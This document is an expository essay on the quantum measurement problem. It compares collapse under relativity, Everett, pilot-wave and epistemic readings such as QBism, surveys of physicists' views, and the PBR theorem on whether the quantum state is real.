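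A hidden influence that can't be used to send messages could still pass between the particles. No-signalling doesn't exclude it, and Bell's theorem rules out the obvious local explanation of their correlations, which is that the particles carried preset results from their source.

Careless use of the collapse rule can appear to break no-signalling. Fewster and Verch describe a scenario, due to the physicist Rafael Sorkin, with three experimenters. Alice is too far from Charlie for light to travel between them in time, but Bob works in an extended region that overlaps both Alice's future and Charlie's past. If Bob can perform any operation that the mathematics assigns to his region, Charlie can in some cases tell whether Alice did anything. Fewster and Verch answer that some of these operations can't physically be carried out within the region. When they model each measurement as a local interaction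 with a probe, the signal disappears. Similar impossible operations also occur in classical field theory, so the paradox isn't specific to collapse.

### Which measurement caused the collapse?

Both laboratories now measure 0 or 1. They are ten light-seconds apart, and by their own clocks the right one measures a second after the left. Anyone at rest in either laboratory would say that the left measurement collapsed the pair. But a traveller flying from left to right at a fifth of the speed of light calculates that the right measurement came first by about a second, and so caused the collapse. Both accounts predict two 0s in 36 per cent of runs, two 1s in 64 per cent, and never one of each.

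For the physical-collapse reading, this disagreement is more serious than one about velocity, because it concerns which event caused the other. Felix Bloch argued in 1967 that it is harmless because, although quantum states in a relativistic theory are ambiguous, all the versions give consistent probabilities.

In 1970, Karl-Eberhard Hellwig and Karl Kraus sought a rule for collapse that every observer could share. They proposed that a detection collapses the state along the surface of its past light cone, which is the same for every observer. The past light cone contains the events from which a signal, at light speed or slower, could have reached the detector. *Wavefunctions and Minkowski Space-Time* (2020) reconstructs the reasoning. If a detector finds a particle here and now, the particle can't be anywhere else at the same moment. Observers in relative motion disagree about which distant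 events belong to that moment, so to satisfy all of them, the state must already have collapsed everywhere outside the past light cone.

An odd consequence is that the collapse happens at distant places before the measurement that causes it. *Quantum nonlocality* (2026) calculates that for a state spread over a length L, the collapse starts about L/2c before the measurement, where c is the speed of light. For a state 600,000 kilometres wide, that is one second. According to Fewster and Verch, Hellwig and Kraus did not commit to the view that anything physical changes at the measurement's past light cone. They called it a "pure convention" to leave the state unchanged inside that cone, and noted that an equivalent formalism would change the state only inside the future light cone.

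Yakir Aharonov and David Albert objected in the 1980s that no such rule gives a satisfactory history of the state. One of their examples is a charged particle in an equal superposition of two distant paths, with half of the expected charge near each. A position measurement then puts all of it near one path. For some observer, there is a moment when the collapse has happened on one path but not on the other. Adding up the expected charge across space at that moment gives half the particle's charge or one and a half times it, although charge is conserved. Collapse along the past light cone has a similar problem.

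Measurements that extend over a region cause another difficulty. *Local measurements of nonlocal observables and the relativistic reduction process* considers a particle with a definite momentum, whose state spreads over a very large region. Measuring the momentum just before the particle is detected would leave this state unchanged, but under Hellwig and Kraus's rule, its outer part has already disappeared. *Collapse of Probability Distributions in Relativistic Spacetime* (2017) replies that Aharonov and Albert wrongly assume that such extended measurements need instantaneous collapse.

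Fewster and Verch avoid the dispute by not joining the two states. The state before the update and the state after it each cover the whole of space and time, and the charge adds up correctly in each. We use the first to make predictions without the result and the second once we have it. This works well, and it is what we would expect on the bookkeeping reading.

Collapse can still be a physical event if it happens instantaneously in one special frame of reference. *Multiple measurements on an uncollapsed entangled two-photon state* (2022) mentions the frame of the microwave background radiation left over from the early universe as a candidate, and reports that Cohen and Hiley found Aharonov and Albert's arguments against this option invalid. The paper also claims that the light-cone rule conflicts with existing experiments on entangled photons. This is hard to reconcile with Aharonov and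 Albert's concession that the rule, which they rejected, gives the right probabilities for local measurements. If there were a special frame, the laws of nature would depend on it, but no-signalling would make it undetectable.

### Everett's relative states

Hugh Everett proposed keeping unitary evolution for everything and seeing whether observers would still report collapses. In the final state of the chain, the system has a definite state only relative to each state of the eye. Relative to "sees 1", the system is in |1⟩, the same state the collapse rule gives.

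Dirac's reason for collapse was that a repeated measurement gives the same result. Let a second device measure the system again:

0.6 |0⟩ |reads 0⟩ |reads 0⟩ + 0.8 |1⟩ |reads 1⟩ |reads 1⟩

The two devices agree in both terms, so an observer who compares them will always find that they agree, even without collapse. An observer who has seen 1 can drop the first term from later calculations as long as nobody measures interference between the terms, which is the same condition that allows the cut to be moved.

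It is less clear how such a state contains the definite experience of seeing 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everett's Relative-State Formulation of Quantum Mechanics* lists several reconstructions of what Everett meant, including many worlds, many minds and a "bare theory", and finds problems with each. The bare theory adds nothing to unitary evolution. An observer who sees 0 and an observer who sees 1 will both answer yes when asked "Did you get one definite result?" By linearity, an observer in a superposition of the two also answers yes. This could explain why people report single results, but it would make those reports misleading. On the many-worlds version, each observer's report is correct about one branch.

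In *Collapse Postulates*, Yudkowsky argues that this leaves no reason to believe in physical collapse. If it existed, it would be the only non-linear, non-unitary and discontinuous change in quantum mechanics. It would also be the only process in physics that is inherently random, sends many starting conditions to one outcome, and acts faster than light. He thinks physicists introduced it because it didn't occur to them that a measurement could have more than one result. Experiments keep finding superpositions in larger systems, so supporters of collapse have to place it later and later.

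The list is a good reason to ask for evidence before adding such a law, but it is a weaker objection than its length suggests. Several entries follow from the same feature, since a random jump to one of a few states must be non-unitary and have many possible starting states for each outcome. One reader objected that nature need not be uniform, and if collapse occurs, the list simply describes it. The list also doesn't count against the bookkeeping reading, because the probability density for the ball in the box changes abruptly too, and many different earlier densities could have led to the same new one.

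Many-worlds is not the only option for someone who rejects physical collapse. A commenter in *debugging the quantum physics sequence* complains that Yudkowsky's essays omit modal interpretations, in which the quantum state never collapses but the other "worlds" are only possible ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes a milder position than Yudkowsky. In *The Zen Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, he accepts the label "Many-Worlder" only in the sense that, for most students, Everett's picture is the best aid to understanding and the closest to the equations.

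Probability is the harder problem for many-worlds, and a reader who defended Yudkowsky's argument admitted that the Born probabilities remained to be explained. Suppose somebody measures a thousand copies of the example state. Every possible sequence of 0s and 1s occurs on some branch. If each sequence counts equally, we should expect about 500 zeros, whatever the weights, because the great majority of sequences contain close to that many. Laboratories find about 360, which is what we should expect if each sequence counts in proportion to its squared weight. But unitary evolution supplies only the weights, so many-worlds needs a further argument that their squares should guide expectations. Deutsch and Wallace have tried to provide one using decision theory. Collapse theories don't have this difficulty, because they build the Born rule into the law for the random event.

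### Pilot-wave theory and the conditional wave function

In pilot-wave theory the quantum state never collapses, but the particles' definite positions give each measurement one result. In the two-slit experiment the guiding wave passes through both slits, while each particle passes through only one. Closing the slit a particle doesn't pass through changes the wave and therefore the particle's path, which is how the theory accounts for interference.

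To see where collapse comes from, write x for the positions of the particles in the measured system and y for those in the device. After the measurement the full wave function is

Ψ(x, y) = 0.6 φ₀(x) χ₀(y) + 0.8 φ₁(x) χ₁(y)

where φ₀ and φ₁ are the system's two states and χ₀ and χ₁ are the device's. The device's particles also have actual positions, Y. Putting these into Ψ gives the system's conditional wave function:

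ψ(x) = Ψ(x, Y)

Since a pointer that reads 0 is in a different place from one that reads 1, χ₀ and χ₁ don't overlap. If the pointer is at 1, χ₀(Y) is zero, the first term drops out, and ψ(x) is φ₁(x) times a number. The conditional wave function has collapsed, although Ψ still contains both terms. The empty term no longer affects the particles unless someone brings the two terms back together, which again requires making everything below the cut interfere.

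The result depends on where the particles were at the start. If their starting positions follow the Born rule, 64 per cent of runs end with the pointer at 1. The theory therefore explains single results in a straightforward way, but it must assume, or separately argue, that the starting positions follow the Born rule.

The most serious problem for pilot-wave theory is nonlocality. Choosing what to measure on one particle can instantly change the path of a distant particle entangled with it, but according to relativity, there is no fact about which distant events happen at the same instant. Valentini, in *Schrödinger's blunder created the quantum measurement problem*, accepts the conflict but thinks it is a weak objection. He argues that the statistics agree with relativity as long as positions follow the Born rule, and that nobody has tested relativity at the level of individual paths. This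 is a fair reply to the charge that experiments refute the theory. But the theory still requires a hidden standard of simultaneity for which there is no direct evidence, much as collapse in a special frame does.

### What the equations leave open

Fröhlich and Pizzo (2026) point out in *The Quantum Mechanics of Experiments* that the textbook rules don't define "measurement", specify when one starts or how long it lasts, or give a cause for the jump. Von Neumann's proof explains why physicists can predict the results of ordinary experiments without answering these questions.

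But neither the proof nor the interaction with the device explains why the device reads 1 in a particular run. If there is a single result, something else must account for it, perhaps the positions of particles or a random event. If both terms are equally real, we still need to explain why each observer seems to see only one result, and why observers should have expected a 1 with probability 0.64.

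## The case that collapse is an update of belief

Some physicists think we don't need to look for a process that makes a quantum state collapse. If the state is something a person knows or believes, it changes when that person learns a result, as other beliefs do. They disagree about whose knowledge or belief it is and what it is about.

### Peierls, Mermin, QBism and Rovelli

Peierls wrote in *In defence of ‘measurement’* (1991) that a density matrix "represents our knowledge of the system". His example is a Stern–Gerlach magnet that splits a beam of atoms in two. The magnet alone doesn't reveal which beam an atom is in, and a second magnet could recombine the beams and recover the interference. A counter in one beam makes that recovery far harder, but for Peierls nothing collapses until someone finds out whether the counter fired. That person then needs a new density matrix because their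 knowledge has changed. Peierls called this change "not a physical process" and saw no reason to expect it to follow from the Schrödinger equation.

On this account each person uses their own density matrix, and two people's matrices may differ because one knows more. But their knowledge can't conflict. If one person knows an atom's vertical spin, another can't also know its horizontal spin, because measuring either destroys knowledge of the other. Peierls expressed this by requiring the two matrices to commute, which means that multiplying them in either order gives the same result.

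The physicist David Mermin showed in *Whose Knowledge?* (2001) that this condition is too strict. For example, someone chooses at random among |0⟩, |1⟩ and |a⟩, and prepares |a⟩. They tell Alice only that the choice was not |1⟩, and Bob only that it was not |0⟩. Alice should assign an equal mixture of |0⟩ and |a⟩, and Bob an equal mixture of |1⟩ and |a⟩. Their density matrices don't commute, although everything Alice and Bob know is true. Mermin defended a weaker condition, also from Peierls, that the product of the two matrices must not be zero. This rules out one person being certain of 0 while another is certain of 1.

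Mermin later moved from knowledge to personal judgement. In *There is no quantum measurement problem*, Mermin (2022) treats a state as a list of one physicist's probabilities for the answers to every question they could ask of a system. A statistician's probabilities also change smoothly while a system develops undisturbed and abruptly when new information arrives, yet, Mermin writes, "Nobody has ever worried about a classical measurement problem." Suppose a device has measured a system but nobody has looked. The system's own state has collapsed, but the joint state of system and device has not. Mermin says that neither is the real state, and that each physicist decides what to treat as the system and what state to assign to it.

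Mermin also helped Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack develop QBism. In *An Introduction to QBism* (2013), they define a measurement as any action an agent takes, in a laboratory or elsewhere, to elicit a set of possible experiences. In QBism, the quantum state represents what the agent expects to experience. According to *QBism and the Greeks* (2014), the act of measuring creates the result rather than revealing a value that was already there.

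For QBists, even a probability of 1 is only a strong belief. Take the two distant particles in the state 0.6 |0⟩ |0⟩ + 0.8 |1⟩ |1⟩. When people in the left laboratory get 1, they become certain that the right particle will also give 1. QBists deny that this certainty implies the right particle now has the value 1, so they don't have to say that it had that value all along or acquired it through some distant influence. *Why I am not a QBist* (2014), though critical, explains that this makes their theory local because it only helps one agent organise beliefs about that agent's own experiences. But it therefore doesn't give a joint account of what happens in both laboratories.

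In Carlo Rovelli's relational quantum mechanics, an observer need not be a person. Savitsky (2025), in *100 years on, quantum mechanics is redefining reality*, contrasts Rovelli's emphasis on relationships between objects with Fuchs's on the subjective side of measurement. For Rovelli, one system has a state relative to another, and that state summarizes their past interactions and what may happen in the next one. A measurement is any interaction that gives a quantity a definite value relative to one of the systems. If a device in a sealed room reads 1, the measured system has the value 1 relative to the device, but the system and device are still in a superposition relative to a physicist outside. Collapse therefore accompanies a physical interaction but doesn't change a state that holds for all observers. "Update of belief" describes this view only loosely, because an observer such as the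 device has no beliefs.

### Collapse and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise probabilities in the light of evidence. Suppose a ball is in one of three boxes, labelled 0, 1 and 2, with probabilities of about 0.36, 0.41 and 0.23. Someone opens box 0 and finds it empty. We cross out that possibility, which leaves a total of 0.64, and divide the other two probabilities by 0.64 so that they add up to 1 again:

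P(1 given not 0) = 0.41 / 0.64 ≈ 0.64

P(2 given not 0) = 0.23 / 0.64 ≈ 0.36

Now take a quantum system with three possible results:

ψ = 0.6 |0⟩ + 0.64 |1⟩ + 0.48 |2⟩

The squared weights are again about 0.36, 0.41 and 0.23. A device checks only whether the result is 0, without distinguishing 1 from 2, and the answer is no. The collapse rule strikes out the first term. The squares of the other two weights add up to 0.64, so we divide each weight by √0.64, or 0.8:

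ψ = 0.8 |1⟩ + 0.6 |2⟩

The probabilities of 1 and 2 are now 0.64 and 0.36, as they were for the ball. In both cases we keep what fits the evidence and rescale it.

The two rules come apart when we bring in a second kind of measurement. If every system in the original example state already had the value 0 or 1, the chance of a would be about 0.54, as it was for the mixed batch. The Born rule instead adds the contributions from 0 and 1 before squaring:

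(0.36 + 0.64)² = 0.36² + 0.64² + 2 × 0.36 × 0.64 ≈ 0.54 + 0.46 = 1

The extra 0.46 is the interference term, and ignorance of a fixed value can't account for it. Models such as Spekkens's toy theory avoid this problem only by giving the system further hidden details.

The order of quantum measurements also matters. Learning two facts about the ball leads to the same probabilities whichever we learn first, and Bayes' rule never lowers a probability of 1. But a system that is certain to give a loses that certainty if we measure 0 or 1. If we get 1, the chance of a falls to 0.64. The chance of getting 1 and then a is therefore 0.64 × 0.64, or about 0.41, while the chance of getting a and then 1 is 0.64. Physicists say the two measurements do not commute.

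Supporters of the bookkeeping reading can reply that measuring 0 or 1 first is a different action from measuring a or b directly, so a person's expectations for the two need not agree. Peierls accepted that when we know as much as possible about a system, we can learn something new only by losing something we knew. QBists start from the rule that nobody should accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Someone who gives 0 a probability of 0.5 and 1 a probability of 0.64 would pay 1.14 for a pair of bets that returns only 1. QBists add the Born rule as a guide to how expectations about different measurements should fit together. Their view is consistent, but it doesn't explain why people who follow the Born rule do so well.

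Collapse consists of two changes, and only the read update works exactly like Bayes' rule. The unread update removes the interference term, which is a physical change. The case for calling collapse an update of belief is therefore strongest for the read update.

### Bell's questions

Peierls was answering Bell's *Against 'measurement'* (1990), which lists words Bell wanted to keep out of any exact formulation of physics. One was "information", about which he asked, "Whose information? Information about what?"

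Peierls's answer to the first question was that each person has their own, within limits. QBists drop those limits and, as *Testing quantum theory with thought experiments* notes, don't require different agents' beliefs to be compatible. An agent can still have good reason to reject a state. Someone who assigns |1⟩ to a thousand copies of the example state, and bets on 1 each time, will lose about 360 bets. Shared evidence also tends to bring people's expectations together. This explains why physicists come to agree, but not why the share of zeros keeps settling near 36 per cent.

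The second question is harder for Peierls than for QBists. What we know is normally true whether or not we know it, and it isn't clear what that truth would be for an atom whose spin has no definite value yet. QBists can answer that the belief is about the agent's own future experience. Bell would have found this disappointing, because he wanted physics to describe the world and thought that restricting it to "piddling laboratory operations" betrayed that aim. QBists don't restrict it to laboratories, since they count any action on the world as a possible measurement. Peierls pointed out that we can apply quantum mechanics to the early universe, when nobody was around, because radiation from that time still reaches us. That explains how we can draw conclusions about the early universe, but Bell was asking for an account of what happened then.

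Bell also asked what qualifies something to make a measurement. Did the world's wave function have to wait for the first single-celled creature before it could jump, or for "some better qualified system . . . with a PhD"? This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that measurement triggers a physical jump. On the bookkeeping reading, there was no state to jump, because nobody had yet assigned one. QBists still need a notion of an agent, but it can be rough if it only has to tell us who can use the theory, just as people can use statistics without an exact definition of "statistician".

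Bell's last complaint is about the step from "and" to "or". After decoherence, the off-diagonal entries are gone for all practical purposes, but the density matrix still contains both readings. Bell was puzzled that so many physicists took the matrix to mean that the device reads 0 *or* 1, when it could equally mean that both readings somehow coexist. On the belief view, the terms are alternatives from the start, because they list what someone might find. This avoids Bell's puzzle, but only by not describing what the device is doing before anyone looks.

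### Detectors, atoms and a falling hammer

In Backreaction's *The Problem with Quantum Measurements* (2019), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder raises a different objection, which starts from the fact that a detector is made of particles that obey the Schrödinger equation. If quantum mechanics is fundamental, we should be able to derive the detector's behaviour from that of its particles, without a separate rule for measurement. Because the Schrödinger equation is linear and measurement is not, Hossenfelder suspects that collapse approximates an undiscovered non-linear process. She doesn't think calling the quantum state knowledge helps, because knowledge isn't fundamental either. In her view, anyone who puts knowledge into the basic laws should explain why the behaviour of wholes no longer follows from that of their parts, or derive the quantum state from something deeper.

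Peierls would have agreed that the detector obeys quantum mechanics. But on his view collapse happens to a description, so there is no reason to derive it from the detector's particles, just as nobody derives Bayes' rule from the motion of a ball. A complete theory of the brain might explain how people reason without establishing how they should. This is a good answer about the update, but it doesn't explain the result. The detector's reading of 1 is a fact about the detector, and it doesn't follow from the Schrödinger equation for its parts. QBists accept this because they think nothing determines the result in advance.

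One reader of the post asked how anyone who thinks wave functions are about human information can say that a hydrogen atom has a particular ground state, its state of lowest energy. Peierls's answer was that if an atom has been alone in free space for a reasonable time, we know it must be in its ground state. Carroll (2022), in *Addressing the quantum measurement problem*, a reply to Mermin, takes the objection further, noting that the energies of atoms' wave functions explain why materials are solid and that an electron's wave function interferes with itself at two slits, which seems more typical of physical stuff than of knowledge. Peierls's answer explains why physicists agree on the atom's state, but not what about the atom makes this the right state to assign.

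Carroll also asked for a precise account of what agents are and what the physical world is. In the letters pages of Physics Today (2022), Mermin objected that Carroll had missed the point by treating Mermin's view as an "epistemic" interpretation. Mermin's point was that probabilities are personal judgements. Unlike knowledge, which has to be true, a judgement need not match any fact about the system.

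In another letter, the physicist Art Hobson argued that wave functions have been collapsing since the Big Bang without help from physicists. He wrote that when a cosmic ray moves a grain of sand on Mars, a measurement takes place even though nobody is there. He also cited an experiment by Roger Carpenter and Andrew Anderson, who connected a Geiger counter to a hammer. They divided the information about the result between two observers so that neither could tell what had happened until they compared notes. Carpenter and Anderson found that the hammer had fallen when the nucleus decayed, not when the observers became aware of it.

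Mermin didn't claim that learning a result makes a hammer fall, so this experiment doesn't refute his view, as Hobson thought it did. Two people who compare notes at noon can conclude that the hammer fell at eleven, and revise their beliefs about eleven o'clock. The grain of sand is the better example, because it raises Bell's question about what happens where nobody is looking. Hobson's own solution is that quantum physics implies a single result without any collapse rule, but unitary evolution alone keeps both terms of the superposition.

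### What QBism implies about minds

QBism puts an agent's experience at the centre of quantum mechanics, but it does not imply that minds control physical events. The quantum state that changes in a collapse is the agent's own set of beliefs about a system such as an atom, and the atom would still exist without the agent. *QBism, Polishing Some Points* says, "If the agent were to go poof, the quantum state would go poof too."

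That paper compares a measuring device to a prosthetic hand, an extension of the agent. The result is an experience that the agent and the outside system share, and it is "unpredictable" and "undetermined". The agent can choose whether to measure "0 or 1?" or "a or b?", and this choice has physical effects because each measurement needs a different equipment setup. Once the equipment is set to measure 0 or 1, however, wanting a 1 doesn't make it more likely. Anyone who believes it does is adding a claim to QBism, and could test that claim by checking whether 1 comes up more often than the Born rule predicts.

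The theory also isn't solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. *QBism* (2016) points out that its account of measurement begins by dividing the world into an agent and an external system, which would be unnecessary if there were only the agent. QBists make a stronger claim than Peierls, because they hold that a measurement brings something new into the world. But they hold that this requires both the agent's action and the external system, so they aren't claiming that awareness produces the result.

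### What physicists say they believe

In 2025 the journal *Nature* surveyed physicists for the centenary of quantum mechanics. According to Gizmodo's *Survey of 1,000 Experts Shows Quantum Physicists Still Can’t Agree on Anything* (2025), it contacted 15,582 of them and received 1,101 replies, a response rate of 7 per cent. Two of its questions asked what the wave function is and whether measurement needs an observer. SelfAwarePatterns' *What physicists believe about quantum mechanics* gives the main answers:

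| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What is the wave function? | Just a mathematical tool | 47% |
| | Partly or completely real | 36% |
| | Only subjective beliefs about experimental results | 8% |
| Does measurement need an observer? | Yes, and it must be conscious | 9% |
| | Yes, but interaction with a macroscopic environment is enough | 56% |
| | No | 28% |

Only 8 per cent chose the answer closest to QBism, but many of the 47 per cent who called the wave function a tool may also see collapse as a change of description. Even among those who thought an observer was necessary, most did not think it had to be conscious.

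Copenhagen, the traditional textbook view associated with Bohr and Heisenberg, was the favourite interpretation of 36 per cent of respondents. Information-based approaches got 17 per cent, many-worlds 15 and pilot-wave theory 7. But "Copenhagen" covers opposite views of the quantum state. Among those who chose it, 29 per cent took the wave function to be real and 63 per cent took it to represent knowledge or information. Maudlin told Gizmodo that some of the survey's categories were misleading and invited contradictory answers. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) reports that only 24 per cent of respondents would call their preferred interpretation correct.

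A second survey that year was open to anyone online and had 1,675 respondents. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports 35.7 per cent for Copenhagen, 11 per cent for many-worlds, 9.2 per cent for QBism and 6.5 per cent for collapse theories. The Copenhagen option described a wave function that "collapses to one state when an object is measured", without specifying whether that was a physical event. The QBism option called the wave function subjective, a reflection of the information an observer has collected. That is at least as close to Peierls's view as the Copenhagen option is, so somebody who agreed with Peierls could reasonably have ticked either.

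Earlier polls were much smaller. *A Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics* (Schlosshauer, Kofler and Zeilinger, 2013) surveyed 33 participants at a 2011 conference in Austria, who could choose several answers. Forty-two per cent chose Copenhagen and 18 per cent chose many-worlds, while the views of the quantum state as knowledge and as something real had almost equal support. Fifty-five per cent said that the observer plays a fundamental role in applying the formalism but no special physical role. Very few gave the observer a special physical role, so supporting Copenhagen evidently doesn't commit people to believing that consciousness causes collapse.

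Nobody in that poll favoured pilot-wave theory, and Schlosshauer and colleagues thought this might be due to who happened to attend. *Yet Another Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics* (2013) reports a survey that put the same questions to people at a conference in Germany, "Quantum Theory Without Observers III", to show other views that the first poll had not represented well. *Another Survey of Foundational Attitudes Towards Quantum Mechanics* (2013) reports answers from 18 of the 21 people at a meeting in the Black Forest, with the caveat that so small a group isn't representative.

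The 2025 surveys reached many more people, but neither used a random sample. Those who answered *Nature*'s survey may care more about interpretation than the 93 per cent who didn't, so the percentages are only a rough guide to physicists' views in general. The lack of random sampling also makes trends uncertain. The Debrief reports that support for information-based views rose from 7 per cent in a 2016 survey to about 17 per cent in *Nature*'s, but cautions that the two used different methods.

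The surveys show that physicists have not reached a consensus and that few respondents think a measurement requires consciousness. They are weak evidence about which interpretation is true, because most of the options predict the same experimental results, so respondents have to choose on other grounds. In the 2011 poll, 58 per cent said that personal philosophical prejudice plays a large role in that choice.

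## Theorems on whether the quantum state is real

When people called the quantum state information, Bell asked, "Information about what?" One answer is that every system has a complete physical condition, called its ontic state, and the quantum state describes what somebody knows about that condition. Collapse would then be much like looking at the ball in the box. This proposal is precise enough to prove theorems about, and since 2012 those theorems have ruled out much of it.

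### A toy theory of incomplete knowledge

The best illustration of this proposal is the toy theory in which an observer can narrow a system's four possible conditions only to two. Spekkens (2008), in *In defense of the epistemic view of quantum states*, numbers these ontic states 1 to 4. Two yes-or-no questions would identify the right one, for instance "Is it 1 or 2?" and "Is it 1 or 3?", but the theory's rule allows an answer to only one of them. There are six ways to narrow four states to two, and each resembles a quantum state. These four matter here:

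- "1 or 2" corresponds to |0⟩
- "3 or 4" corresponds to |1⟩
- "1 or 3" corresponds to |+⟩, the equal superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2
- "2 or 4" corresponds to |−⟩, which is (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2

Suppose we know that a system is in 1 or 2. We measure whether it is in "1 or 3" or in "2 or 4", and get "1 or 3". The system must have been in 1 before the measurement, since only 1 fits both facts. If the measurement never disturbed the system, we would now know its exact ontic state, which the rule forbids. So the measurement must sometimes swap 1 and 3, and we can't tell whether it did. Afterwards we know only that the system is in 1 or 3. In quantum terms, |0⟩ has collapsed to |+⟩.

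This collapse is partly an update of knowledge, from "1 or 2" to "1 or 3", and partly a physical disturbance that may have moved the system from 1 to 3. The disturbance explains why the order of measurements matters. If we had asked "1 or 2?" first, the answer would certainly have been yes, but after the other measurement it is yes only half the time. Spekkens assumes that an observer's knowledge does not affect the disturbance, since otherwise there would have to be "a physical influence exerted by the mental state of the observer".

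Interference also has a simple explanation in the toy theory. A system in |0⟩ or |1⟩ gives |−⟩ half the time, but one in |+⟩ never does. The counterpart of |+⟩ is "1 or 3", which takes one ontic state from "1 or 2" and one from "3 or 4". It shares no ontic state with "2 or 4", the counterpart of |−⟩, so that result can't occur.

The toy theory has versions of many other quantum effects, including teleportation and the impossibility of copying an unknown state. But it lacks Bell's correlations, and it also lacks the continuous range of quantum states, so the example state with weights 0.6 and 0.8 has no counterpart in it. An ordinary computer can also simulate it efficiently, so it can't account for any exponential advantage that quantum computers have. Spekkens also admits that he has no good answer to the question of what quantum states would be knowledge about.

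### Einstein's argument for an incomplete state

In June 1935, Einstein wrote to Schrödinger about a paper he had just published with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen. Podolsky had drafted it, and Einstein complained that the main point was "buried under scholarship". *Einstein's 1935 Letters to Schrödinger and Popper* reconstructs the letter's simpler argument, which we can apply to the distant particles in the state 0.6 |0⟩ |0⟩ + 0.8 |1⟩ |1⟩.

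If the left laboratory measures "0 or 1?" and gets 1, the right particle's quantum state becomes |1⟩. If it measures "a or b?" instead and gets a, the right particle's state becomes about 0.49 |0⟩ + 0.87 |1⟩. Einstein assumed that the real condition of the right particle can't depend on which measurement someone makes far away. He called this the separation principle. Two different quantum states can therefore belong to the same real condition, so Einstein concluded that the quantum state is not a complete description.

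The toy theory works just as Einstein imagined. Suppose two distant systems are both in ontic state 1, but we know only that their states are the same. Measuring the left system can tell us that the right one is in "1 or 2" or, with a different measurement, in "1 or 3", but the right one stays in state 1 throughout. However, Bell's theorem rules out local theories of this kind, so we can't take the separation principle for granted.

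### ψ-ontic and ψ-epistemic models

Harrigan and Spekkens formalized Einstein's question as a definition in 2010, as Oldofredi and Calosi (2021) explain in *Relational Quantum Mechanics and the PBR Theorem*. Preparing a system in a quantum state ψ puts it in one of several possible ontic states, each with some probability. In a ψ-ontic model, two different quantum states never lead to the same ontic state, so the ontic state determines the quantum state. In a ψ-epistemic model, at least one pair of quantum states overlaps, meaning that both can lead to the same ontic state.

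Nigg, Monz and colleagues (2012), in *Can different quantum state vectors correspond to the same physical state?*, illustrate overlap with dice. One container releases a die only if it shows an even number, and another only if it shows a prime. If we receive a die showing 2, we can't tell which container it came from. Overlap would similarly explain why no measurement can reliably distinguish |0⟩ from |+⟩. In the toy theory, these two quantum states share ontic state 1.

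A single overlapping pair is enough to make a model ψ-epistemic. Barrett, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2013), in *No ψ-epistemic model can fully explain the indistinguishability of quantum states*, call this definition very weak, but note that it makes results against such models stronger. A ψ-ontic model doesn't have to treat the quantum state as a material thing. In such a model, the ontic state determines the quantum state, just as a particle's position and momentum determine its energy.

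### The Pusey–Barrett–Rudolph theorem

Pusey, Barrett and Rudolph (2011), in *On the reality of the quantum state*, proved the best-known theorem against ψ-epistemic models. It appeared in a journal in 2012 and is usually called PBR. The proof makes two main assumptions:

- Every isolated system has an ontic state, and the probabilities of measurement results depend only on the ontic states of the systems measured.
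- Systems that people prepare independently have independent ontic states.

Suppose that |0⟩ and |+⟩ overlap. Then, whichever one someone prepares, the system has a probability of at least q > 0 of being in an ontic state that they share.

Two people now each prepare a system in |0⟩ or |+⟩. Because the preparations are independent, both systems end up in the overlap with probability at least q². If q were 0.2, this would happen in at least 4 per cent of runs. In those runs, the physical condition of the two systems is compatible with all four pairs of states the people could have prepared.

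Somebody then brings the systems together and makes a joint measurement with four results. These are the corresponding states:

result 1: (|0⟩ |1⟩ + |1⟩ |0⟩)/√2

result 2: (|0⟩ |−⟩ + |1⟩ |+⟩)/√2

result 3: (|+⟩ |1⟩ + |−⟩ |0⟩)/√2

result 4: (|+⟩ |−⟩ + |−⟩ |+⟩)/√2

If both people prepared |0⟩, result 1 can't occur, because each of its terms requires one of the systems to be in |1⟩. Every other result is likewise impossible for one combination. Mansfield (2014), in *Reality of the quantum state*, lists all the probabilities:

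| States prepared | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 | Result 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 and + | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| + and 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| + and + | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

When both systems are in the overlap, the device must still give some result. If it sometimes gives result 3, it must also sometimes do so when the two people have prepared |+⟩ and |0⟩, because the same ontic states arise from that preparation. But quantum mechanics predicts that |+⟩ and |0⟩ never give result 3. Results 1, 2 and 4 lead to the same contradiction with other combinations of preparations. So q must be zero, and |0⟩ and |+⟩ can't overlap.

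In the toy theory, they can overlap only because it has no measurement like this one. If both systems were in ontic state 1, every result of such a measurement should be impossible for some combination.

Quantum states that are more alike require more systems. For two states whose inner product (a measure of how alike they are) is cos θ, the proof works with n systems if

2^(1/n) − 1 ≤ tan(θ/2)

The example state and |1⟩ have an inner product of 0.8, so tan(θ/2) is 1/3. The left side is about 0.41 for two systems, which is too large, but it falls to 0.26 for three, which is small enough. For any two different states, some number of systems is enough, so every model that satisfies both assumptions and agrees with quantum mechanics is ψ-ontic.

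### What it costs to reject an assumption

PBR is a no-go theorem. Such a theorem shows that certain assumptions conflict with a theory's predictions, so we have to give up at least one of the assumptions (Del Santo and Gisin, *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, 2026).

QBists reject the ontic state, as does anyone who treats the quantum state as only a tool for predicting measurement results. The PBR theorem doesn't apply to these views, as Pusey and colleagues acknowledge. But people who hold them can't explain an experiment's results by the state the system was in beforehand.

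Oldofredi and Calosi argue that the PBR theorem doesn't apply to relational quantum mechanics either, because Harrigan and Spekkens define the ontic state as the same for every observer. They also looked for a relational version of the theorem and concluded that there isn't one. Avoiding the theorem this way means accepting that no single list of facts about a system holds for every observer.

Someone who wants both an objective ontic state and overlapping quantum states has to reject independence. Mansfield points out that this assumption rules out even ordinary correlations that two devices might get from a shared past, and constructs a model that uses such correlations. Each system is sometimes in the overlap, but never both at once, so the case that leads to the contradiction doesn't arise. The model reproduces every number in the table, and choosing how to prepare one system has no effect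 on the other.

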